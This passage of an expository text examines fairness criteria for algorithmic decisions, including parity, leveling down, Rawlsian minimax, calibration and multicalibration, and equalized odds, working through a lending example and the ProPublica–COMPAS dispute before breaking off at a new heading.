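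Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. Suppose an employer rejects a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa because of a generalization about Black candidates' qualifications. The immigrant may have suffered little racial injustice that the employer could compound, yet the decision seems troubling in the same way. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen is also skeptical. According to the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020), he finds it more plausible that people have a duty not to worsen the position of those who are already unjustly badly off. That duty would protect Darnell too, whatever the lender's reason for refusing him.

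Eidelson's argument depends on whether a change in lending weakens the pattern. He imagines a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria to include more Black applicants, many of whom then default and lose their homes. If they end up worse off than they would have been without the loans, the change may be a setback, and his principle would favor the original criteria despite the larger racial gap in lending. He therefore gives a strong reason to care about selection rates but no reason to equalize them regardless of the consequences.

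### Careless selection and real differences

Parity restricts how many people a lender approves in each group but not which people. If the lender approves the 800 members of group A with passing scores, it could satisfy parity by drawing 800 members of group B by lot. On average, 352 of them would repay and 448 would default. It could also satisfy parity by approving all 500 members of group B with passing scores and 300 of the others. In that case, 400 would repay and 400 would default. Dwork and colleagues warned that a decision-maker could deliberately choose unqualified members of a group and later cite their failures to justify discriminating against the group.

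Parity can also rule out perfectly accurate decisions. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would approve 620 people in group A and 440 in group B, which violates parity. Defenders of parity can reply that unjust circumstances caused the difference in repayment, but Hertweck and colleagues devised a case in which that reply doesn't help.

Hertweck and colleagues imagine a severe congenital disorder for which everyone has the same inborn risk. Discrimination has forced many mothers in the green group to live near chemical factories, whose pollution makes the disorder more common among their children. A treatment before birth cures it but causes a migraine about once a month. If doctors could predict the disorder perfectly, they would treat more green than orange patients, which violates parity. To restore parity, they would have to leave a sick child untreated or treat a healthy one.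 Nobody has a complaint about the accurate policy, while the person misclassified for the sake of parity would have a strong one. Because the groups had equal potential and the injustice is plain, their rule supports parity in this case, which is the wrong answer.

Their other counterexample is a flood in which parity seems right even though there was no past injustice. Rescue drones save more people in the dense city, where most of the orange group lives, than in the suburbs, where most of the green group lives. The groups live apart only because their members mildly prefer to live near their own group. If the rescue service maximizes the number of lives saved, an orange person might be ten times as likely to be rescued as a green one. Hertweck and colleagues think that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, and that the service should move some way toward equal rescue rates even if it saves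 fewer people. They concede that this example is less secure than the other.

Everyone in the flood needs rescue, whereas only some patients benefit from the treatment. Loans are more like the treatment, because a person who defaults may lose a home or a good credit record. If the lender reaches parity by raising group B's selection rate to 80%, it approves 300 more people. The extra loans probably help the 60 who repay but may well harm the 240 who default. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the morality of a fairness criterion depends on how the decisions distribute benefits and harms, not only on what caused the groups to differ.

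### Priority for the worst-off

The political philosopher John Rawls offered a way to judge such distributions. In his thought experiment, the original position, people choose the institutions of their society without knowing what sex, talents or social class they will have in it. Rawls argued that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if the better positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if the inequalities benefit the worst-off, a condition called the difference principle. Baumann and Rumberger illustrate this condition with doctors' high salaries, which are acceptable if they draw enough people into medicine to benefit everyone, including the worst-off.

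Computer scientists have adapted the difference principle into the minimax criterion, which selects the classifier whose worst-served group does as well as possible. Let *L<sub>j</sub>*(*θ*) be the average loss in group *j* under a classifier with settings *θ*, where the loss measures how bad each decision is. The criterion is then

min<sub>*θ*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> *L<sub>j</sub>*(*θ*).

In *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), Diana, Gill and colleagues developed training methods for this criterion, using overall error, false positives or false negatives as the loss. On some datasets, they found the criterion strictly preferable to equalizing the groups' losses.

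*From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) gives a version of the original position that fits the formula, in which people know how features and outcomes are distributed within each group but not which group they will belong to. The paper also notes that the criterion is Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. The criterion uses each group's average, so small benefits to many members can offset a great harm to one.

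What the criterion requires depends on the choice of loss. If the loss is the share of wrong decisions, the lender's original rule already satisfies the criterion, since it has a 26% error rate in each group and no other rule based on the same scores would make fewer errors. If the loss is the share of creditworthy people refused, group B is worse off, at 22.7% against 6.5%. The criterion then requires the lender to approve everyone, including all 940 people who would default.

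A more sensible loss would count the harm to applicants from both wrongful refusals and defaults. Suppose a wrongful refusal does one unit of harm to the applicant and a default does *h* units. Lending to 300 more people in group B prevents 60 wrongful refusals and causes 240 defaults, so it reduces the group's total harm only if 240 × *h* is less than 60, or *h* is less than a quarter. If a default does more harm than that, priority for group B gives the lender no reason to make these loans.

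### Whether Rawls's principles apply to one lender

*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that Rawls applied his principles to the basic structure of society, meaning the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements. This structure shapes people's prospects over a whole life. A single bank's model usually has less influence, because an applicant whom one bank refuses can try another. Taxes, schools and public benefits are also better suited to helping the worst-off than a bank's approval rule. In Rawls's theory, a bank could treat its customers as fair laws require and leave the difference principle to the legislature.

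The answer may be different if most lenders use the same model. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued at the Copenhagen workshop that a single algorithm used throughout lending or hiring could repeatedly exclude the same people. A credit score on which nearly every lender relies, or the law that governs such scores, is much more plausibly part of the basic structure than one lender's threshold is. Even then, the worst-served group in a lender's data need not be the worst-off in society. Eidelson similarly argues that the worst-off people seldom have the borderline qualifications that would let them benefit from a changed hiring rule, so an employer might help them more by keeping its old rule and giving them the money it saves.

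One can also give priority to the worse off without accepting the rest of Rawls's theory. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They care about how well people's lives go in absolute terms, not about the gap between one person and another.

### The leveling-down objection

The lender could also reach parity by lowering group A's selection rate to 50%. It would then refuse 300 more people in group A, 180 of whom would have repaid, and group B would gain nothing. This is called leveling down, and the philosopher Derek Parfit used such cases against the view that equality is good in itself. If a city abolished public housing because it could not distribute the housing equally, a strict egalitarian would have to say that the result was better in at least one respect, although it was better for no one. A prioritarian can deny that it was better in any respect.

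| Policy | Selection rates (A, B) | Change in group A | Change in group B | Correct decisions, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 80%, 50% | – | – | 1,480 |
| Parity at 80% | 80%, 80% | none | 60 more repaid loans, 240 more defaults | 1,300 |
| Parity at 50% | 50%, 50% | 180 fewer repaid loans, 120 fewer defaults | none | 1,420 |

The last two policies satisfy statistical parity equally well, and in practice engineers tend to choose the more accurate one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why that favors leveling down. Changing a decision lowers accuracy least where the classifier's prediction is least certain. Refusing a person in group A with a score of 0.6 reduces the number of correct decisions by an average of 0.2, while approving a person in group B with a score of 0.2 reduces it by 0.6. The most accurate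 policy with equal selection rates therefore approves 50% of each group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran introductory examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In every result they reported, the software narrowed the gap both by improving the disadvantaged group's figures and by worsening the advantaged group's. By their definition, such a loss is leveling down only if the other group's gain didn't require it, and they acknowledge that the tests didn't settle this. They blame the usual practice of reporting only the difference between groups, which doesn't show who gained and who lost. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on image recognition, where most methods for equalizing true positive rates lowered the average rate in every group.

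The harm is clearest in medicine. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a program that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among White patients. Doctors could have it flag more Black patients, which would lead to some unnecessary scans, until further false alarms became unacceptable. If a gap remained, they could close it only by missing more cancers among White patients, which would help no Black patient.

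The minimax criterion rules out parity at 50% in the lending example. Parity would raise the share of creditworthy people refused in group A from 6.5% to 35.5%, which is worse than the 22.7% refused in group B, the worst-served group before the change. *M$^2$FGB* (2025), which presents a training method based on the criterion, adds that in convex problems (a mathematically well-behaved class) a minimax solution never hurts the privileged group unless the other group gains. This holds if there is only one solution. If several rules tie, the criterion doesn't distinguish between them. For example, if the lender could not reduce group B's 22.7%, it could raise group A's share to the same figure, refusing about 100 more creditworthy people, without increasing the maximum. Breaking ties in favor of the next-worst-off group prevents this.

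Most egalitarians care about how well off people are as well as about equality, so they can reject parity at 50% because it makes people too much worse off. Eidelson and defenders of substantive equality have a further reason to reject it, since they want disadvantaged groups to have more opportunities and it provides none. The objection is therefore stronger against parity as a target for engineers than against the moral views that led people to it.

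Leveling down can sometimes be justified by its later effects. During a dispute over same-sex marriage, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the courts settled the law, and many gay and lesbian residents welcomed this as a step toward equal rights. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, which expressed contempt for its Black residents. Mittelstadt and colleagues use both cases to show that the meaning of leveling down depends on its purpose. They also accept that an advantaged group may have to lose something when the good is scarce, as with college sports budgets that have long favored men.

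Scarcity could matter in lending too. If the lender can make only 1,300 loans, it can reach parity at 65% by moving 150 of them from group A to group B. Ninety people in group A who would have repaid lose their loans, and 30 people in group B who will repay get loans. This is a poor exchange on most views, but it isn't leveling down, because someone benefits.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates with a minimum rate for every group, which engineers would meet by "leveling up". A minimum selection rate of 80% would not change lending to group A and would require 300 more loans to group B. It would rule out equalizing the two groups' rates at 50%, but would still produce 240 more defaults. A minimum true positive rate in cancer screening directly guarantees something patients need, whereas a minimum selection rate for loans guarantees only that people can borrow. A regulator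 who wanted to help group B would also have to find out what happens to borrowers who cannot repay.

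## The view that a score should mean the same for everyone

The lender can foresee those 240 defaults because a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of repayment in either group. On a widely held view, this consistency is what a fair classifier owes the people it scores. The matching criterion is calibration within groups. With *S* for the score and *Y* = 1 for repayment, it requires

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*) = *s*

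for every score *s* and every group *a*. A weaker version requires only that the share be the same in every group, whether or not it equals the score. COMPAS roughly meets the weaker version. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, with a score of 7 out of 10, 60% of White defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

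Suppose instead that people with a score of 0.6 repaid 60% of the time in group A and 45% of the time in group B. A loan officer who trusted the scores would lend to people in group B who were more likely than not to default. An officer who knew about the discrepancy would have to check an applicant's group before interpreting the score.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021) examines eleven statistical criteria in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups. He imagines that each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

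In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labeled rates, the results are as follows.

| Rate | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
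| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Accuracy | 16/20 = 80% | 12/20 = 60% |

The predictor violates every criterion on Hedden's list except calibration within groups. Unequal base rates do not explain these violations, since half the people in each room get heads. Yet the predictor uses only the label, which has nothing to do with the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. If it is perfectly fair, fairness cannot require any of the criteria it violates.

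The obvious objection is that rooms are not like races or sexes. Hedden agrees that nobody has been oppressed because of their room and that the room doesn't influence anyone's coin, but he replies that a single counterexample shows that a condition isn't necessary. This works against the claim that fairness requires equal error rates between any two groups. A critic can still claim, more narrowly, that fairness requires them between groups with a history of oppression, and the coin example doesn't refute that claim. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness.

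His argument also concerns predictions, not what people do with them. He compares a fair predictor with unequal effects to a charge for driving in a city at rush hour, which may burden poorer drivers most. The city could exempt them, but he thinks it should keep the charge and cut their income tax instead. Where such remedies are politically impossible, he accepts that there can be good reason to modify or abandon a fair predictor.

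Calibration within groups can also require a lender to use the protected trait. In the earlier example with two districts and two banks, deleting the trait gave half of all applicants a score of 0.602. Among those applicants, 62% of group A and 44% of group B would repay, so the score is right overall but slightly too low for group A and much too high for group B. Once group membership is known, district and bank don't help predict repayment, so the only calibrated scores the lender can offer are 0.62 for everyone in group A and 0.44 for everyone in group B. A defender of anti-classification would find those scores intolerable. Hedden discusses a similar case and says he would be inclined to give up blindness to the trait rather than calibration.

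### Base-rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva thinks that calibration within groups demands too much. His alternative, base-rate tracking, requires the gap between two groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates:

E[*S* | *A* = *a*] − E[*S* | *A* = *b*] = P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *a*) − P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *b*).

The lender in the example passes, since both gaps are 0.62 − 0.44 = 0.18. Scores that are calibrated within groups always pass, because the average score in each group equals that group's base rate. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show that base-rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases.

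Eva supports his criterion with a case that Hu (2024) examines in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. An insurer gives drivers with good credit an accident risk of 5% and drivers with bad credit a risk of 10%. The true risk for young drivers is 3.75% whatever their credit. For old drivers it is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad credit. If the four groups are equal in size, young and old drivers have the same average score and the same accident rate, and Eva considers the scores fair to both. But old drivers with good credit get the same score as young drivers with good credit, who are riskier. Hu replies that the insurer's leniency toward other old drivers is little consolation to them. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks fairness is owed to individuals.

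The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection, that base-rate tracking forbids equal average scores when the groups differ, even though people sometimes think it fair to ignore a real difference. For example, airports screen everyone's bags although some passengers pose more risk than others.

### Why a single threshold maximizes expected benefit

If scores mean the same for everyone, it seems natural to hold everyone to the same threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a decision-maker who maximizes expected benefit will apply the same threshold to everyone. Let *d*(*x*) be the probability that the lender approves someone with features *x*, and *p*(*x*) the probability that they repay. Suppose again that the lender gains *g* on a repaid loan and loses *l* on a default. Its break-even score is then *c* = *l* / (*g* + *l*), and lending to that person earns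 (*g* + *l*) × (*p*(*x*) − *c*) on average.

The lender's expected profit per applicant is therefore

(*g* + *l*) × E[*d*(*X*) × (*p*(*X*) − *c*)].

The decision about one applicant doesn't affect any other applicant's term in this average, so the lender can maximize each term separately. It should approve everyone whose *p*(*x*) is above *c* and refuse everyone whose *p*(*x*) is below it. Since *c* is the same for both groups, so is the threshold.

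The result depends on what counts as a benefit. A lender that placed more value on a repaid loan to group B, perhaps because of its long-term effect on wealth, would have a larger *g* for that group and so a lower threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out these effects. They also note that jailing a defendant who is the sole caretaker of her children does more harm than jailing one without children, and that a university may want the best class rather than the best individuals.

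A decision-maker who must also equalize selection rates or false positive rates will usually need a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County. If judges detained the riskiest 30% under a single threshold, they would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates would be 32% and 14%, respectively. Equalizing overall detention rates would increase violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%.

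### Inframarginality

Error rates can differ between groups under a single threshold because they depend on everyone in each group, including people whose scores are far from the threshold. Economists call this inframarginality. Suppose another 100 people with a score of 0.2 join group B, and the lender refuses them all. Twenty of them would have repaid and 80 would have defaulted. The group's false positive rate falls from 28.6% to 25% and its true positive rate from 77.3% to 73.9%, although the lender has not changed its treatment of anyone.

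A gap in error rates is therefore weak evidence that a lender holds groups to different standards. Elzayn and colleagues tested the threshold more directly by looking at borrowers who only just qualified.

Positive predictive value has the same defect, even though it resembles calibration. Equalizing it makes an approval, like a calibrated score, mean the same in both groups. The lender's approved applicants repay 72.5% of the time in group A and 68% in group B, and the lender could equalize these rates by refusing 300 of the 500 best applicants in group A. It has cheaper options in this example, but *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) shows that when positive predictive value must be equal, a decision-maker can sometimes do best by selecting a group's least promising members and passing over its most promising ones.

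### Calibrated scores that discriminate

Calibration does not require a lender to use all the information it has. The lender can ignore everything it knows about the members of group B except the group's base rate, give them all a score of 0.44, and refuse them all. This satisfies both calibration within groups and the single threshold, yet 200 people with an 80% chance of repaying get no loan. The theorem about thresholds does not protect them, because it takes the lender's features as given.

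Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a judge who uses this trick to release every White defendant. In their example, 20% of each racial group would reoffend, and the judge detains anyone who scores above 30%. He uses prior arrests to separate Black defendants with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every White defendant a score of 20%. Redlining worked similarly, except that lenders ignored information about the group they wanted to exclude. An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell whether a decision-maker ignored information or never had it.

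The decision-maker doesn't need a bad motive, either. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, point out that a program designed to maximize a lender's returns might concentrate on groups with more profitable applicants and give everyone in a poorer group the same low score.

### The many groups a person belongs to

A deeper objection from Hu is that calibration within groups cannot give a person's score a single meaning, because everyone belongs to many groups. She imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8, meant to indicate an 80% risk, to people in eight groups of equal size.

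| | Man, 35 | Woman, 35 | Man, 20 | Woman, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| White | 100% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race and by age, since the average is 80% for Black people, White people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. But they are not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a 20-year-old White woman, has a risk of 80% based on her race or her age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the "reference class problem". Someone who says that calibration by race gives Emily's score the same meaning as a Black man's assumes that race is the right group for both.

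Adding more groups cannot fully solve this. For any imperfect predictor, one can define a group that contains only the people it gets wrong, and the predictor's scores will not be calibrated for that group. Hu also argues that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate directly and would no longer need calibration's assurance.

A defender could make the weaker claim that scores mean the same on average for each race. Hu thinks this offers little comfort to the individuals being scored, though she leaves open that calibration may matter for some other reason. One such reason is that checking calibration can reveal whether scores overstate the risk of Black defendants as a group. If they do, many of those defendants have a complaint, whatever the right reference class for each one may be.

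Her objection is also relevant to Hedden's method. He describes the people in his example only by their coin and their room, so he never has to consider which other groups they belong to.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a technical answer, which is to calibrate scores within a very large collection of overlapping groups. A predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance *α* if, for every group *G* in the collection and every score *s*,

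|*s* − average true chance among members of *G* with score *s*| ≤ *α*,

with an exception for at most a fraction *α* of each group. The collection might contain every group that one can define by combining four attributes, or by a small decision tree, provided that the group is not too small. It cannot contain every possible group, because only perfect predictions would then qualify.

Their algorithm corrects one group at a time:

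1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Search the collection for a group in which the people with some score *s* have the outcome noticeably more or less often than *s*.
3. Shift those people's scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such group remains.

A correction for one group can upset the scores of another that overlaps with it, so it isn't obvious that the loop ever ends. The proof that it does tracks the total squared error, the sum of (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>*)², where *p<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s true chance and *x<sub>i</sub>* her current score. Suppose the algorithm shifts the scores of *m* people by *δ*, their average value of *p<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>*. The squared error then falls by

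2*δ* × Σ(*p<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>*) − *mδ*² = 2*mδ*² − *mδ*² = *mδ*².

The algorithm makes a correction only when *m* and *δ* are both above some minimum, so each correction reduces the error by at least a fixed amount. The error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. In practice the algorithm has to estimate *δ* from a sample, but the argument still holds if the estimates are close enough.

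Suppose the negligent lender has given everyone in group B a score of 0.44, and that the group has three income bands of 200, 300 and 500 people, with repayment rates of 80%, 60% and 20%. If the collection includes these bands, the algorithm raises the first band's scores by 0.36 and the second's by 0.16, and lowers the third's by 0.24. These corrections reduce the squared error by 25.9, 7.7 and 28.8 respectively. They also restore the lender's original scores, so it approves 500 people instead of none.

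These corrections make the predictions more accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that any predictor can be made multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, and that when this changes its scores a lot, accuracy always improves. The main drawback is that their algorithm takes longer to run as the number of groups grows.

Hu grants that multicalibration may improve predictions but says it helps with what scores mean only to the extent that it comes close to solving the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) concedes that two multicalibrated models can still give the same person different scores. But the people they disagree about form a group, and at least one of the models must be miscalibrated on that group. Correcting that model and repeating the process removes the disagreement. This is a good answer to the question of which model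 to believe, but it doesn't show that the agreed score is right for Emily, since both models may lack a relevant fact about her.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) makes the method more practical by removing the need to list groups in advance. The user names only the features to protect, and the program trains decision trees on those features and the model's scores to find where the scores are wrong. It stops when further rounds no longer improve predictions on data held back from training. On eleven public datasets, it reduced the largest calibration error in any group by an average of 56%, compared with 1.4% for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm, though its reduction was only 4% on a dataset of credit card defaults. When the researchers measured only a short list of groups chosen beforehand, the older algorithm did much better, reducing the error by 36%, compared with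 54% for MCGrad. Meta, where most of the researchers work, now uses the program on hundreds of models.

Researchers have also begun to relax the method's requirements. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) develops ways to use weak labels to measure and correct the scores, without a separate set of clean labels. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) discusses evidence that multicalibrated predictors can adapt to a new population without retraining, but notes the exact scope of this guarantee needs more work. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the idea from average outcomes to the spread and shape of outcomes, such as how much hospital stays vary among similar patients.

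Hébert-Johnson and colleagues stress that multicalibration cannot correct biased records. It also cannot distinguish between people whose available features are the same. If the lender uses only income, it will still refuse the 100 people in group B's lowest band who would have repaid.

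## The view that errors should fall equally, and the conflict it meets

The lender refuses 100 of the 440 people in group B who would repay, but only 40 of the 620 in group A. On another view of fairness, applicants who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in either group, and it isn't enough for their scores to mean the same.

### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, expressed the view in two criteria. Equalized odds requires

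P(Ŷ = 1 | *A* = *a*, *Y* = *y*) = P(Ŷ = 1 | *A* = *b*, *Y* = *y*)

for both outcomes, *y* = 1 (repayment) and *y* = 0 (default). In other words, the groups must have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires the equation only for *y* = 1, so it ignores how the lender treats people who would default. Despite its name, it is much narrower than the moral ideal of equality of opportunity. The lender in the example fails both criteria, since its true positive rates are 93.5% and 77.3%.

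A lender that knew exactly who would repay would satisfy both criteria, although it would violate statistical parity. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage of the criteria, because a more accurate classifier can satisfy them more easily. They also argue that the criteria move the "burden of uncertainty" from applicants to the decision-maker. A lender that cannot tell which members of a small group are reliable would normally refuse most of them. Under equal opportunity, it has to approve enough of them and bear the losses from defaults, which gives it a reason to collect better information.

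They illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and a hypothetical lender that profits only from people with at least an 82% chance of keeping up with all their debts. With one cutoff for all races, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people in the same position. The lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit with the single cutoff, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under statistical parity. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the one it found hardest to classify.

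But the lender can sometimes pass the burden on to applicants. In the worked example, it could raise group B's true positive rate to 93.5% by approving about 358 more people with a score of 0.2, of whom about 286 would default. Or it could lower group A's rate to 77.3% by refusing about 168 people with a score of 0.6, of whom about 101 would have repaid. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the extra loans lose the lender 215 units and the extra refusals only 34. A profit-maximizing lender would therefore level down, and reliable applicants in group A would bear most of the burden.

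### What people are accountable for

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, derive the criteria from theories of equality of opportunity. They divide the facts about a person into those for which others may hold her accountable and those that are morally arbitrary, such as her race. They leave this division to democratic decision and to experts in each field. They define a person's advantage as the benefit she receives minus the benefit she deserves given the facts for which she is accountable. Equality of opportunity then requires equally deserving people to have the same prospects of advantage, whatever their group.

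| Criterion | What a person deserves depends on | Benefit she receives | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | nothing (everyone deserves the same) | the decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | her true outcome | the decision | Rawlsian |
| Equal predictive values | her predicted outcome | her true outcome | luck egalitarian |

To derive equalized odds, one assumes that people who would repay a loan deserve it and people who would default do not. Among those who would repay, a person's advantage is 0 if she gets the loan and −1 if she doesn't. Among those who would default, it is 1 with the loan and 0 without it. Two social groups then have the same prospects exactly when their true positive rates are equal and their false positive rates are equal. Heidari and colleagues call this Rawlsian because Rawls held that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it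 should have the same prospects, whatever their social background.

Luck egalitarians, who object to any inequality for which people are not responsible, point out that circumstances also affect how much effort people make. The economist John Roemer therefore proposed measuring a person's effort by her rank among people in the same circumstances. Suppose two women, Alice and Anna, have five and three years of education, and two men, Ben and Bob, have seven and five. Under the Rawlsian theory, Alice should have the same job prospects as Bob, who has as much education as she does, but under Roemer's she should have the same prospects as Ben, because each is the more educated of the two people of their sex.

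Heidari and colleagues derive equal predictive values from Roemer's theory by assuming that people deserve what the classifier predicts for them. The law does something similar when it punishes drunk drivers for the risk they create, though few of them cause an accident, so the assumption is less odd than it sounds. The derivation is weaker where it treats approval as the same rank in both groups. In the lending example, the lender approves the top 80% of group A and the top 50% of group B. An applicant who outranks 30% of her group therefore gets a loan in group A but not in group B, although Roemer would regard applicants at that rank in either group as equally deserving. Equal predictive values do not correct this, so their link with luck egalitarianism seems loose.

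The case for equalized odds is more direct, but it depends on whether people are accountable for their true outcomes. Heidari and colleagues warn that past injustice may have affected those outcomes. If employers' prejudice causes some people to default, equalized odds would still let a lender treat them as undeserving.

### Care, cost and evidence

Babic and Johnson King, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, argue from a decision-maker's duty to care equally about each group, rather than from what applicants deserve. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. In the lending example, the lender makes 5.5 bad loans for every wrongful refusal in group A and 1.6 in group B, so it seems much more willing to take a chance on people in group A.

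Hellman accepts that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but denies that they are unfair in themselves. In her view, fairness requires the lender to give each kind of mistake the same weight in both groups. But the ratio also depends on the base rate, so equal weights need not produce equal ratios. The example supports her view, since the lender applies one threshold to everyone and the ratios differ only because more people in group B have low scores.

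On Long's view, a decision-maker should weigh the risk and harm of error equally for each group, and the threshold should reflect any difference in how much a mistake harms each group. Unnecessarily high bail, for example, may be a heavier burden on people who are already poor. This can justify a lower threshold for group B if its members have fewer other places to borrow, but it gives no reason to keep lowering the threshold until the error rates are equal.

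Grant argues that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay have more trouble proving it. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". It explains what is troubling about the 100 wrongful refusals in group B, and why someone might reject Hedden's argument from coins and rooms, where nobody's social position makes their coin harder to read. But if the problem is poor evidence, the most direct remedy is better evidence, and equal error rates are at most a substitute.

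Hardt and colleagues cautioned that a violation of their criteria is a reason to investigate but does not prove unfairness, and that meeting the criteria does not prove fairness either. They constructed two cases in which outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution. In one, the most accurate score adds the applicant's race to a feature such as financial activity, which looks like racial profiling. In the other, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between the races and determines the chance of repayment. Both scores violate equalized odds to the same degree, and no test that uses only outcomes, groups and scores could distinguish them.

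### The COMPAS dispute

Equal error rates became a public issue in May 2016, when the news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches had errors. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anyone who scored above 4 as flagged for higher risk. It counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years.

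The records of 7,214 defendants either covered the full two years or showed an earlier rearrest. The results for the two largest racial groups were as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (rearrested) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate (of those not rearrested, share flagged) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (of those rearrested, share not flagged) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
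| Positive predictive value (of those flagged, share rearrested) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

In a bail decision, "positive" means flagged as risky, whereas in the lending example it means approved for a loan. Defendants who would not reoffend correspond to reliable borrowers, so the counterpart of equal opportunity is an equal false positive rate across groups.

In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the developer, Northpointe, "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains that the company judged COMPAS by its positive predictive value, while another group of critics judged it by calibration. Using ProPublica's data, she confirmed that COMPAS roughly meets both standards at the cutoff of 4. Some critics also thought that cutoff was too low, but she found that the error rates remained far apart at 7.

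Differences in the defendants' records explained part of the gap. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

ProPublica and Northpointe also argued about the data. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters denied that they had manipulated their samples to make the scores look less accurate. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found an important mistake in how ProPublica had assembled the two-year data. A mistake about how many reoffenders to include would distort the base rates and predictive values more than the error rates, because each error rate is calculated only among people who were rearrested or only among people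 who were not.

The data record arrests rather than crimes, and no recalculation can fix that. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than White ones, some White defendants who count as false positives did reoffend, and comparing the two groups' false positive rates is misleading.

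Researchers still cite ProPublica's result as a leading case of algorithmic discrimination, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) does. But soon after its publication, mathematicians and computer scientists showed that any imperfect score with equal predictive values must have some gap of this kind.

### Why the criteria conflict

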